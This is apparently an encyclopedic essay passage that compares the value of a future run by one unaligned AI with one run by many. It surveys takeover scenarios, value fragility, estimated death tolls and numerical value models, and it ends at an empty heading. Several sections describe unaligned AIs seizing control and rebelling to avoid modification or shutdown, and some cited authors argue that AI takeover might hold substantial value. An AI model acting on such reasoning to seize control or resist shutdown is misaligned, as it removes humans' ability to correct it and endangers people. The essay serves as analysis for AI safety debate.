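# Many unaligned AI agents or a single unaligned optimizer: comparing the value of the two futures

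## What are the two futures being compared?

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence whose goals match what its makers, or humanity at large, intend. If that effort fails and AI systems become much more capable than people, machines with other goals could gain control of the future. Early writing about this danger mostly described a single AI that surpassed every rival and then ruled alone. Power could instead be spread among many AIs with different goals, which would compete, trade and perhaps fight, with none able to overrule the others. Philosophers, economists and AI safety researchers disagree about which failure would be worse, partly because they mean different things by "many AIs" and "worse".

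### Unaligned AI and the paperclip maximizer

An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity intended, and it need not be malicious. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), along with the examples of an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi forever.

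Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which works equally well for any end. This is his answer to newcomers, who tend to object that an AI clever enough to take over the world would see that paperclips don't matter. The thesis is consistent with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire, but it doesn't depend on it. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an AI could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational,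 but he could still be good at planning.

Bostrom notes some limits to the thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More important for this comparison, the thesis is only about which goals are possible, so it can't be used to predict which goals a particular method of building AI will produce. The paperclip maximizer is therefore an extreme example of an unaligned AI, not a prediction of what a typical one would be like.

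Bostrom's companion idea, instrumental convergence, explains why such an AI would want the whole world. A few intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and keeping one's goals unchanged, help with nearly any final goal. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, argues that a paperclip maximizer has little to lose by rebelling, because if it starts making paperclips while people still control it, it can expect them to modify it or shut it down.

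*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the picture of one agent with one goal. It argues that humans have many values, which different situations trigger and which often conflict, and that large language models answer differently from one prompt to the next because their training texts contain a great range of human aims. It concludes that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would keep several values because they make an intelligent agent adaptable. The observation about language models is fair, but an agent can adapt without having several final goals. A paperclip maximizer would also switch between mining, diplomacy and research as circumstances changed, and Bostrom expects intelligent agents to revise their subgoals constantly. Still, the paper gives a reason to treat the AI with exactly one goal as a simplification, because an AI that controlled everything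 might want many things.

### One AI, a few, or billions

In the first future, a *single optimizer* controls the world and directs nearly all resources to one goal. To gain control, it would need a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

A single optimizer is a special case of what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could each be a singleton. One could also arise without a ruler, if every advanced agent came to hold the same values, or if a moral code spread until it was in everyone's interest to follow and enforce it. A singleton may also contain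 a vast number of independent agents who pursue their own ends, as a liberal state does.

This definition is broad enough that a thousand unaligned AIs, each with a different goal, would form a singleton if they were bound by a treaty none could break. They would divide the world among themselves, which a single optimizer would not do. Anyone who argues that a singleton would be good or bad therefore has to say which kind they mean.

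The second future is a *multipolar outcome*, a lasting situation in which several or many AIs hold power and none can overrule the rest. The term comes from international relations, where scholars call a world unipolar if it has one centre of power, bipolar if it has two, and multipolar if it has more (EA Forum, 2021). Writers on AI usually call anything with more than one centre multipolar, so two AIs in a standoff count. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein sort outcomes this way in *The Polarity Problem*, by whether one superintelligence or several shape the future. The situation has to last because if five AIs compete until one of them wins, the result is the first future.

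A handful of rival AIs and a population of billions are both multipolar, but they would behave differently. Among three or four great powers, each has to consider what every other will do, alliances form and shift, and one reckless member can do serious harm to all of them, so game theory suits this case. In a very large population no single AI matters much, and the better tools are the economics of markets and the theory of evolution. These tools yield results that don't follow for a group of four. For example, according to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, if new AIs draw on a common pool of resources when they are created, the population will probably grow until resources run short, because the AIs that copy themselves most will come to make up most of it.

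### Four meanings of "many AIs"

Many AIs can mean many copies of one AI, because companies run a trained model as a large number of instances with the same weights, the stored numbers that hold what the model has learned. Whether a million instances amount to a million agents depends on what they care about. Forethought describes the two extremes in discussing whether people could pay AIs not to rebel, using ten cents a day as an example. If each copy cares as much about money paid to other copies as about money paid to itself, paying one copy is enough to win over all of them, and the copies amount to one agent. If each cares only about its own payments, people must pay every one. Bostrom similarly suggests that when software minds can swap memories and copy themselves at will, it makes more sense for some purposes to count them by their final values than by their bodies or personalities.

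A second meaning is many *value systems*. A value system is what an agent ultimately wants, as distinct from the means it uses. There may be far fewer value systems than AIs. In principle there could also be more, if one AI is built as a compromise among several sets of aims.

How many value systems the AIs have and how power is divided among them are separate questions. If a thousand AIs have a thousand goals and one of them holds 99 per cent of the resources, the other 999 goals will have little influence on the future. How intensely the AIs compete is a third question. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith declines to define competition but lists its usual features: scarcity, some process that picks winners among agents or strategies, and winnings that make the next win easier. AIs that have divided up territory and can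 easily defend it might compete very little, while identical but selfish copies of one AI might compete intensely even though their values don't differ in any interesting sense.

Arguments in favour of many AIs are mostly based on variety of values and divided power, while arguments against are mostly based on competition. A world could have some of these features without the others, so both sets of arguments could be correct about different worlds.

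### A comparison between two failures

Alignment has failed in both futures compared here, and they may differ only in how many AIs are in control and how those AIs relate to one another. Much popular discussion of one AI versus many is instead about how best to make AI safe. For example, Ramez Naam's *Two AI futures to choose from* contrasts a "Singleton" world, where safety comes from one AI that trustworthy people have designed impeccably, with a "Plural" world, where safety comes from giving almost everyone access to powerful AIs that check one another.

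Both futures assume that alignment has failed, which removes one of the best-known arguments for having many AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI wins everything, there is a ninety per cent chance that it doesn't share them. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs almost certainly will. They tentatively judge the large population safer, though they caution that long wars between AIs could harm humans. This argument depends on the aligned tenth, and without it a supporter of many AIs needs other reasons. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humans might keep some influence as junior partners in a coalition, as small states do, even if most of the AIs are unaligned. Another reason is that unaligned goals may overlap with good ones by accident, and more AIs give more chances for this to happen.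 For the comparison to be fair, the goals in both futures have to come from the same pool. Comparing one AI that has hideous goals with many that have nearly human ones would assume partial alignment in the second future only.

### Worth more to whom?

Existing humans may judge the two futures by whether they and their children survive, and on what terms. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take this standpoint when they ask which outcome is safer for humanity.

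A total utilitarian holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. Most of the resources an AI civilization could reach lie outside the solar system, so the fate of a few billion humans would make little difference to the sum compared with whatever fills the galaxies. The value of the future would depend mostly on whether the AIs or the things they make are *moral patients*, beings whose interests count in their own right, and on how well their lives go. On this view, a future without humans could be very valuable, and one where humans live comfortably on a reservation on Earth could have close to zero value.

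Another standard is variety for its own sake. Thomas Aquinas remarked that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels are not therefore better than an angel and a stone. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe 2022) takes up this idea, using a definition on which diversity grows with the number of categories, how evenly things are spread among them, and how different the categories are. Someone who values diversity in this sense for its own sake would prefer a universe of paperclips, statues and sonnets to one of paperclips alone, even if nobody were there to enjoy it. Baum and Owe conclude that many kinds of diversity have value in themselves, but that this value may be weak beside other values. Variety also doesn't strictly require many AIs. Bostrom points out that a superintelligent singleton might increase its own internal diversity if that served its goals.

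The judges and the AIs also differ in how much they gain from extra resources. With *linear values*, each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the one before. A paperclip maximizer, for example, values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first. With *diminishing-returns values*, a modest share satisfies most of what the agent wants. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes "easygoers" who would like the Milky Way to be a pleasant utopia and care little about what happens beyond it. With *threshold values*, resources are worth nothing until there are enough of them. An AI that wants to complete one enormous calculation gains nothing from having 90 per cent of the computers it needs, and further computers are useless to it once it has finished.

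If each of these agents could choose between a certain tenth of the universe and a one-in-ten chance of all of it, the linear agent would be indifferent and the easygoer would take the tenth. The agent with a threshold would take the tenth if that were enough for its project, and would otherwise gamble. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes a more extreme agent, whose satisfaction doubles with each added unit of resources. It would accept near-certain ruin for a tiny chance at slightly more, so it would be dangerous to live alongside.

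Two equally unaligned AIs can differ enormously in what it takes to live alongside them, as a numerical example from Forethought shows. If an AI has linear values and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe will keep it from trying. Another AI sees the same odds but has steeply diminishing returns, with utility 1 − e^(−0.01w) for a wealth of w dollars. Its utility reaches 0.63 at $100 and can never exceed 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. If it believes there is a 51 per cent chance that people will honour a promised payment, it will prefer the deal once the payment gives it a utility just over 0.98, which takes about $394.

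### How the debate developed

Robin Hanson argued in a 1998 paper, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", that without a singleton a race to colonize space would use up much of what the racers hoped to gain. In 2004 Bostrom raised the worry that unchecked competition could eliminate what people value in life, and a year later he set out the idea of a singleton and guessed that one would more likely than not emerge. His *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt mainly with a single dominant AI and gave multipolar scenarios one chapter. *Superintelligence 17* names Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the opposing view, that multipolar outcomes are more likely, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of competing emulations, software copies of human brains. The question returned to wider discussion in 2025 and 2026, after forecasts of very capable AI within a few years had become common.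 *Multipolar AI is Underrated* complains that most plausible scenarios on such short timelines assume power will end up in one place. Carlsmith's talk asks whether good values can compete with rivals such as "locust-like" values, which favour growth and consumption for their own sake. Forethought has examined how much trade between different moral views could achieve.

Some people think the number of AIs hardly matters, because a universe of paperclips and staples is as worthless as one of paperclips. Others think many AIs would be better, since at least one may care about something good and could trade for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes a similar point about people, that the correct moral views are less likely to be represented when only a few hold power. A third group prefers a single AI, because they expect competition among many to erode whatever was good in their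 mix of values, or expect rivals to waste it on threats and war. People concerned mainly with human survival often favour many AIs because humans could play them off against each other or join a coalition, though they also have to worry about humans being harmed when the AIs fight. Still others doubt that anyone could influence how many AIs end up in control.

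## How much value would a future run by one unaligned AI hold?

Most people who worry about AI takeover think a future run by one unaligned AI would hold almost no value. They think that steering the future hard toward almost any goal except the right one would leave almost nothing worth having, even if the AI hated no one. If they are right, the baseline for judging a future with many unaligned agents is about zero.

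### Why a small error in values might cost nearly everything

This view rests on value fragility, an idea that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made central to the debate about AI risk. In Joe Carlsmith's general version, if two value systems differ even slightly, a future optimized intensely for one will be worth little by the standards of the other. He intends this to apply to any two value systems, including those of two humans.

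In everyday conditions, agents with similar values mostly want the same things, because they have few options and whatever is good by one agent's standard tends to be good by the other's. A powerful optimizer searches a much larger set of options and picks the one that scores highest by its own standard. That option is usually extreme in some way and may score poorly by the other standard. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimize for it.

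Carlsmith mentions total and average utilitarianism as an example of two similar value systems, but they can favour very different futures. A total utilitarian cares about the sum of wellbeing, and an average utilitarian cares about wellbeing per person. If each runs a village of 100 people and can't change who lives there, they will choose identical policies, because the sum and the average rise and fall together. Suppose instead that each has a million units of resources and can create people from scratch, and that a person with r units has a wellbeing of √r − 1. The total utilitarian does best by creating 250,000 people with four units each, which gives each a wellbeing of 1 and a sum of 250,000. The average utilitarian creates one person with all the resources and a wellbeing of 999. The one-person world achieves 0.4 per cent of the highest possible total wellbeing, and the crowded world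 achieves 0.1 per cent of the highest possible average. If the resources grow a hundredfold, both figures fall by about a factor of ten.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Carlsmith compares this to the fact that a gun can fire at any target, which doesn't mean that nobody can aim one. The thesis shows that an AI could have a bad goal, and value fragility adds a reason to expect one. If only a tiny set of goals leads to a good future, goals that narrowly miss that set are as bad as goals far from it.

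Carlsmith himself is unsure how much of this to believe. The argument needs an AI that optimizes that hard, and the paperclip maximizer, with its single linear goal and equal concern for the whole future, does so by assumption. A real AI might get 99 per cent of what it wants from a modest share of resources, or follow rules about how to act as well as aiming at outcomes. But he also cautions that if an AI has several wants, the one that can use the most resources will probably determine what happens to most of the galaxies.

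Paperclips are also a poor example of a slightly wrong value, because even a paperclip maker that optimizes only weakly produces very little that humans care about. Carlsmith's more realistic case is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. He finds it much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before its future diverged from a good one.

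The value of such a future also depends on whether agents who start out with different values would come to agree after long reflection. If many would, an AI with somewhat wrong values might correct itself. If hardly any would, value fragility applies among humans too, and most people would find each other's ideal futures nearly worthless. Anyone who fully accepts the fragility argument should therefore expect little value from a universe run by a randomly chosen human, so a human-run future looks like a weaker benchmark for judging the AI's.

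### Children or corporations

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would still be morally valuable. He observed that many people expect to be happy with whatever their AI descendants choose to do, and find paperclip maximizers too silly to take seriously. He suspects that they are thinking of AIs as children, and thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations people create. Instead of automated children who make strange art among the stars, the future might then hold an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximizing profit, or some garbled descendant of profit. Christiano thinks neither analogy is accurate enough to settle the question.

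He argues that an AI can deserve moral consideration and still want worthless things. Compassion is a reason not to mistreat a conscious AI, but not a reason to give it the universe. He fears that companies will soon be able to build AIs that are better than humans at seeming human, and that anyone who objects to the automated PepsiCo will then look like a monster.

Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. To show that some unaligned AIs would qualify, he describes a scheme that he admits is insane. Humans would simulate an Earth until evolution produced a civilization, test whether its members would do the same for others, and if so, hand over the real world to them. If every decent civilization did this, they would in effect trade worlds, which seems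 better for all of them than a one-in-ten chance of extinction. The simulated people would not have been aligned with human wishes, but they might do about as well with the universe as humans would. The example shows that good successors are possible, but it is much weaker evidence that commercial training would produce them.

Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms could recover 25 per cent of the expected value that people lose by failing at alignment. He added that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. The guess seems to allow for people choosing which unaligned AI to build, so it is probably too high for an AI that nobody chose. In a later comment, he doubted that good results would come by luck. Even if the objects an AI wants to exist turn out to be conscious, the result probably won't hold much value, because nothing is optimizing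 for their experiences.

### Could unaligned AIs do as well as humans?

Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) argues that a future run by unaligned AI might hold a lot of value. Barnett starts from total utilitarianism, which gives human wellbeing and preferences no special weight. On that view, alignment with human preferences makes the far future better only if it makes AIs more likely to be conscious or to want a universe full of conscious beings with good lives. He finds the evidence for both effects weak.

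He argues that octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, though their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Consciousness therefore seems to evolve fairly easily. Aligned and unaligned AIs would also be trained in much the same way. An AI with an arbitrary goal might enjoy pursuing it, as some people get satisfaction from a luxury wristwatch.

Barnett argues that few people are total utilitarians, and that when people bring other conscious creatures into existence, they mostly do so to eat them. He expects that people with aligned AI would spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. In his view, an AI trained on human writing would pick up human moral concepts, and it could turn out more utilitarian than humans, because humans are not very utilitarian. He concludes that for a total utilitarian the value of alignment is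 uncertain and plausibly about neutral, though he thinks alignment is clearly good for the people alive today.

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disagreed with Barnett in the comments. He argued that economic activity produces good experiences only as a by-product, and that someone with mature technology who created them deliberately could get far more from each unit of computation. Suppose, for illustration, that deliberate effort is a thousand times as efficient. A civilization that used 1 per cent of its computers this way would get about ten times as much value from them as from the other 99 per cent. The total value would then depend almost entirely on how much of the universe went to someone who was trying to do good with it.

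Greenblatt expects that share to be substantial under human control. If people who hold 10 per cent of the wealth want to use it for good on a vast scale while the rest compete for status, the status seekers will bid for things that take little computation, such as land on Earth and beautiful stars, so the others can buy the computers cheaply. He also expects humans who reflect for a long time to agree with him more often than AIs would, because current training is likely to give AIs messy and oddly specific values. Even two agents who both want to maximize good experiences could disagree so much about which ones are best that each would get less than a hundredth of the possible value from the other's work.

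Barnett answered that selfish happiness counts as much as any other kind, so an AI that gave itself intense bliss would be doing what a utilitarian wants. Greenblatt doubted that current training produces AIs that care about their own experiences rather than about outcomes in the world. He also pointed out that selfish agents have no particular reason to create more agents. Ten billion happy humans, or a fixed number of happy AIs, would hold very little value compared with a universe that someone had deliberately filled with good lives.

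Another commenter, Rohin Shah, used a toy model to argue for human control. In the model, a million value systems can be expressed in human moral concepts, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. Your values get a weight of one in a thousand in an aligned future, but an expected weight of only one in a million under an unaligned AI, which draws its values at random from the million. Barnett objected that wanting to create good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of minds might arrive at, rather than one arbitrary item in a million. Shah thought that humans arrive at it partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, which AIs may lack.

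Greenblatt is more convincing about where value would come from, since Barnett gives no reason to think that by-products could match deliberate effort. It is unclear whether unaligned AIs would make that effort, and nobody in the exchange had much evidence about what AIs will want. Barnett's case is also weaker for a single optimizer than for the AI civilization he mostly has in mind. If one mind controls everything, there may be only one set of preferences to satisfy. There would be no minority of altruists to buy cheap computers, unless the AI's own goal included altruism.

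Barnett later restated his position in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. He calls human extinction a devastating tragedy but denies that it would be astronomically bad, because an AI civilization could still fill the universe with value. One reply extended Greenblatt's argument, claiming that most future wellbeing would exist in "hedonium", matter arranged to produce wellbeing as efficiently as possible, so the experiences of the AIs that built it would matter little. Other critics find this whole line of thought dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians inside AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs.

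Tom Davidson gives a more detailed reason for optimism about AI values in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas companies train AIs to be kind and can monitor them far more closely than society monitors people. An AI that has seized power has defied its training, so we should expect worse of it than of the average AI. But Davidson thinks this is mainly evidence that the AI didn't learn to obey and respect limits. Its long-term goals may be better than that failure suggests, because anyone who cares about outcomes has some reason to want control.

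Davidson also recognizes the main weakness in this argument. Developers increasingly train AIs on tasks in automated environments, where a program scores the result. This could instil drives such as making steady progress and avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require, and a universe run by an AI with those drives might hold little that people value. He still expects such an AI to create a lot of good, since some of its training would have aimed at kindness. Commenters objected that reinforcement learning often produces goals that its designers never intended and that humans might not recognize. The objection is serious because Davidson extrapolates much of his optimism from chatbots whose training focused on good manners. He is also comparing the AI with a human dictator, so he could be right even if both futures are poor.

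### What a single controller could prevent

Some advantages of having one AI in charge hardly depend on what it wants. It has no rivals, so it can rule out wars between AIs. It can choose how fast to expand, and so avoid the wasteful race into space that Hanson describes. It can also stop competition from favouring whichever agents grow most ruthlessly.

The value of a future is roughly the resources available multiplied by the value each unit yields, which depends on the AI's goal. A single optimizer might keep half the universe from being wasted in war, but if it wants paperclips, it will only use those resources to make more paperclips. A total utilitarian gains from the peace only if the AI's goal is at least partly good or if the wars would have involved suffering. Humans living nearby benefit much more directly.

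Humans might also survive. Greenblatt estimates the odds in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, autumn 2025). Unless the AI took steps to protect people, its industrial expansion would kill everyone, for instance by boiling the oceans. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping them only as software copies might reduce the loss to a trillionth. Even a faint preference for human survival could therefore be enough for the AI to keep people alive.

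Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a faint motive to spare people. Some might care a little about people, and others might expect a reward from aliens who care about them. He thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that a faint motive would not be enough, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is roughly 70 per cent. After accounting for deaths in the takeover itself and a few other possibilities, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other cases about 35 per cent of people die, so the expected death toll is around half of humanity.

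These figures cover takeovers in general, by one AI or by many. A single controller should do somewhat better. Greenblatt thinks a faint motive to spare people could fail in an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate, because any AI that slowed down for people's sake might fall behind. He also expects fewer deaths when the AI is more powerful, since a weaker one would have more reason to kill people to secure its position. An AI strong enough to rule alone would therefore probably kill fewer people.

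Two objections make this less reassuring. One commenter put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, reasoning that if developers had managed to instil real concern for people, the takeover would probably not have happened. Another critic pointed out that a tiny share of the universe is still enormous. If a billionth of the reachable universe is one galaxy, sparing humanity could mean giving up a hundred billion stars. An AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000 would give up eight million stars to save eight billion people, but it would value a galaxy over ten thousand times as much as those people. An AI with linear values would therefore need to care about people much more than slightly, and a slight preference would be enough only if the AI had diminishing returns on everything else it wants.

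### Goals that involve suffering

A future run by one unaligned AI could be worse than an empty universe, even if the AI weren't cruel. Value fragility can obscure this possibility, because a universe of paperclips has nobody in it to be harmed. But the AI might build huge numbers of worker minds, and if pain were an efficient way to guide them, it would have no reason to leave pain out. Evolution has relied on pain in a wide range of animals, which suggests that it may be a simple solution to a common problem. Humans developed empathy partly because they had to live with one another, a pressure that an AI ruling the universe alone wouldn't face.

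The AI's goal could also concern people directly. Humans are prominent in everything an AI learns from, so training might give it strong preferences about what happens to them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, and expects that if it happened, the result would be somewhat worse than nothing, though far better than a universe designed for suffering. Commenters on Christiano's question debated a related case, an AI that wants the human species to continue and cares about nothing else. One thought this would be much worse than extinction in a nuclear war. Another expected the AI to keep people unconscious in sealed containers, because suffering people might try to kill themselves.

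Davidson argues that sadism and revenge are more likely in a human ruler than in an AI, which makes deliberate torture the least probable of these outcomes. Even a small probability of it can still matter a great deal. If 2 per cent of possible unaligned optimizers would fill the universe with joy, 2 per cent would fill it with equally intense suffering, and the rest would make paperclips, the expected value would be exactly zero. Anyone who thinks suffering weighs more than joy would then prefer an empty universe. An AI that wanted suffering and controlled everything could use every galaxy to produce it, and nobody could stop it or bargain with it.

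## Does dividing power among many unaligned AIs improve the odds?

Under a single optimizer, the outcome depends on one AI's goal. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of having good values. A single optimizer therefore has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, while in a large population about a tenth of the AIs will almost certainly be aligned, because the proportion in a large sample settles near the underlying probability (the law of large numbers).

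If alignment has failed, the 10 per cent can represent the chance that an AI has good goals by luck. The arithmetic is the same, but the true figure could be far lower, especially if small errors in an AI's values would eliminate nearly all of the future's value.

### How many allies would humans need?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that humanity may survive among mostly unaligned AIs if a critical mass of them are aligned. They don't say how large that critical mass must be, and the odds of survival depend heavily on it. Suppose the AIs are equally powerful, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, and humanity survives only if at least a twentieth of them are aligned. One AI then gives a 10 per cent chance of survival, and a hundred AIs give about 98 per cent. If humanity needs a fifth of them to be aligned, five AIs give a 41 per cent chance, since one aligned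 AI is enough. Ten AIs give 26 per cent, and a hundred give about 0.2 per cent, far worse than the 10 per cent chance with a single AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that adding AIs might always make humanity safer, but it doesn't if humans need a larger share of aligned AIs than the population is likely to contain.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if lasting wars between AIs were likely enough, humanity might do better to gamble once on a single AI, because a small recurring risk can add up to more than a large risk faced once. If war among AIs had a 1 per cent chance per century of wiping out humanity, the chance of survival would fall below 10 per cent after about 23,000 years. They still judge a population of AIs safer, and they start from that judgement when they model attack and defence between AIs.

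### What is a tenth of the power worth?

Their measure is human safety, but to compare the value of the two futures, we need to know how a future's value depends on s, the share of power held by AIs with good values. Let f(s) be that value, on a scale where f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1.

With one AI, s is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the future is 0.1 × f(1) + 0.9 × f(0) = 0.10, regardless of the values of f between 0 and 1. With a very large population of equally powerful AIs, s is almost exactly 0.1, so the future is worth f(0.1). The expected share is 0.1 in both cases, and the population is better only if f(0.1) is greater than 0.1.

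| Value of the future | 1 AI | 10 AIs | 100 AIs | Very many AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(s) = s (linear) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| f(s) = √s (concave) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| f(s) = s² (convex) | 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.01 |

These functions are only illustrations. On the concave curve, a small share of power in good hands achieves a lot, so a guaranteed tenth of the power is worth more than three times as much as the gamble. On the convex curve, a small share achieves very little, so the gamble is worth ten times as much as the guaranteed tenth. Most of the change in either direction comes with the first ten AIs.

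How much s varies depends on how evenly the AIs share power as well as on how many there are. If one AI holds half the power and a thousand others split the rest evenly, s varies about as much as it would with four equal AIs.

If f is linear, the two futures have the same expected value and differ only in risk. Forethought gets the same result in a model of human powerholders. Beyond a certain number, adding more powerholders brings the share of the future controlled by good ones closer to its expected value without raising that value.

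Someone might still prefer many unaligned AIs to a single optimizer because that future is less of a gamble. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Michael Zhao argues against giving risk this extra weight. He says that each moral choice is one of a long series, and that over the whole series all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to have always picked the option with the highest expected value. His argument seems less persuasive for AI takeover than for choosing between charities, because no other choice is big enough to make up for a bad takeover.

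### Which moral views fit which curve?

In the essay "No Easy Eutopia", part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill ask how close we could come to the best possible future by the standards of different moral views. On their scale, a future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. They call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best by its standard, and "fussy" if very few do.

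Total utilitarianism is the standard linear view, on which each region of space adds its own value regardless of what happens elsewhere. A tenth of the galaxies, used well, is worth a tenth of what all of them would be worth. This calculation therefore gives a total utilitarian no reason to prefer either future. On linear views, it is hard to achieve most of the possible value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilization that never left the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others, which means that an AI with roughly good values might produce very little value with its share. Good AIs would then be rarer than one in ten, but this lowers the value of both futures equally, so they remain tied.

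Bounded views, on which the value of the world can't exceed some limit, fit the concave curve only if the limit applies to the difference that Earth's civilization makes and is low enough to reach. If the limit instead applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of alien civilizations, anything that AIs from Earth do is a tiny addition. A smooth curve is almost straight over a tiny stretch, so the view is linear in practice.

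In that case the value curve bends much more sharply than √s. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living on Earth or beyond. Suppose a future can't be much better than this. A tenth of the reachable galaxies is 2 billion galaxies, far more than such a utopia needs, so the population of AIs would score nearly 1 against 0.10 for the single AI. Even if only one AI in a million were good, the good ones would still hold about 20,000 galaxies.

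*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, poses a very similar choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future, with extinction otherwise. Moorhouse and MacAskill's intuition strongly favours the guarantee, but they conclude that it is mistaken. One of their objections is that if the value of the difference we make is bounded, we can rank one option above another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value. Accepting their argument removes much of the moral case for a concave curve.

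The curve could still be concave for practical reasons. In the discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a commenter pointed out that concentrating power among fewer people makes it more likely that none of them has the right values, but also more likely that an unusually large share of them do. These effects cancel out if value is linear. Concentration is worse only if people with the right values holding 10 per cent of power is less than ten times as good as their holding 1 per cent, which could be true if a small group can trade for most of what it wants. MacAskill confirmed that he had intended this argument.

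Few moral views lead directly to a convex curve. One would follow if doubling the resources more than doubled the value, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find this very implausible, partly because it would justify a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly faster. A better reason to expect a convex curve is that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a very low score on one makes the whole value low. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02. If a future had two such factors and each equaled s, the share of power in good hands, its value would be s².

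But this works only if the factors describe the future as a whole. If each AI runs one region and the value of the regions adds up, a good AI can get every factor right in its own region, and the curve is linear again. The curve is convex if the good AIs want something they can't achieve on their own territory, such as equality across civilization. Politics could also make it convex, since a tenth of the votes might be worth nothing if the AIs decided by majority vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a society could ban the most valuable goods.

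### When some of the AIs create suffering

So far the calculation has treated every AI without good values as harmless. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of AIs would create good lives, 1 per cent would create equally intense suffering, and the rest would make paperclips. On a linear view, the single AI and the large population still have the same expected value, 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

On a bounded view with a low limit, the answer depends on how goods and bads combine. Suppose the limits are 1 for goods and −1 for bads, and each group in the population has enough galaxies to reach its limit. If we apply the limits to goods and bads separately and then add the results, the population scores 1 − 1 = 0, while the single AI, which is still a gamble, has an expected score of 0.09. Without the AIs that cause suffering, the population would have scored 1 and the single AI 0.10, so a hundredth of the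 population reverses the ranking. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that counting goods and bads separately is more natural, and calculate that using even one part in 10²² of all resources for bads, about one star system's worth, could stop a future from being mostly great.

If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, the population scores nearly 1, because the good AIs have ten times as many resources as the harmful ones. But if the harmful AIs made up 11 per cent, its score would drop to nearly −1, while the single gamble would be worth only −0.01. Moorhouse and MacAskill see this reversal as a reason to doubt the method. A commenter on their summary suggested avoiding it by multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. Then a population of AIs does very well if the bad ones create nobody. If they fill their nine-tenths of the universe with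 minds whose lives are neutral, average welfare falls to a tenth and the two futures have equal value.

A large population is also more likely to include a rare but disastrous AI. Forethought models "destroyers", who could wipe out all value single-handedly. If one AI in 10,000 were a destroyer, a thousand AIs would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one, and ten thousand would have a 63 per cent chance. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one actor could do so much damage, since the others would probably foresee the danger and demand safeguards.

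### If we don't know which view is right

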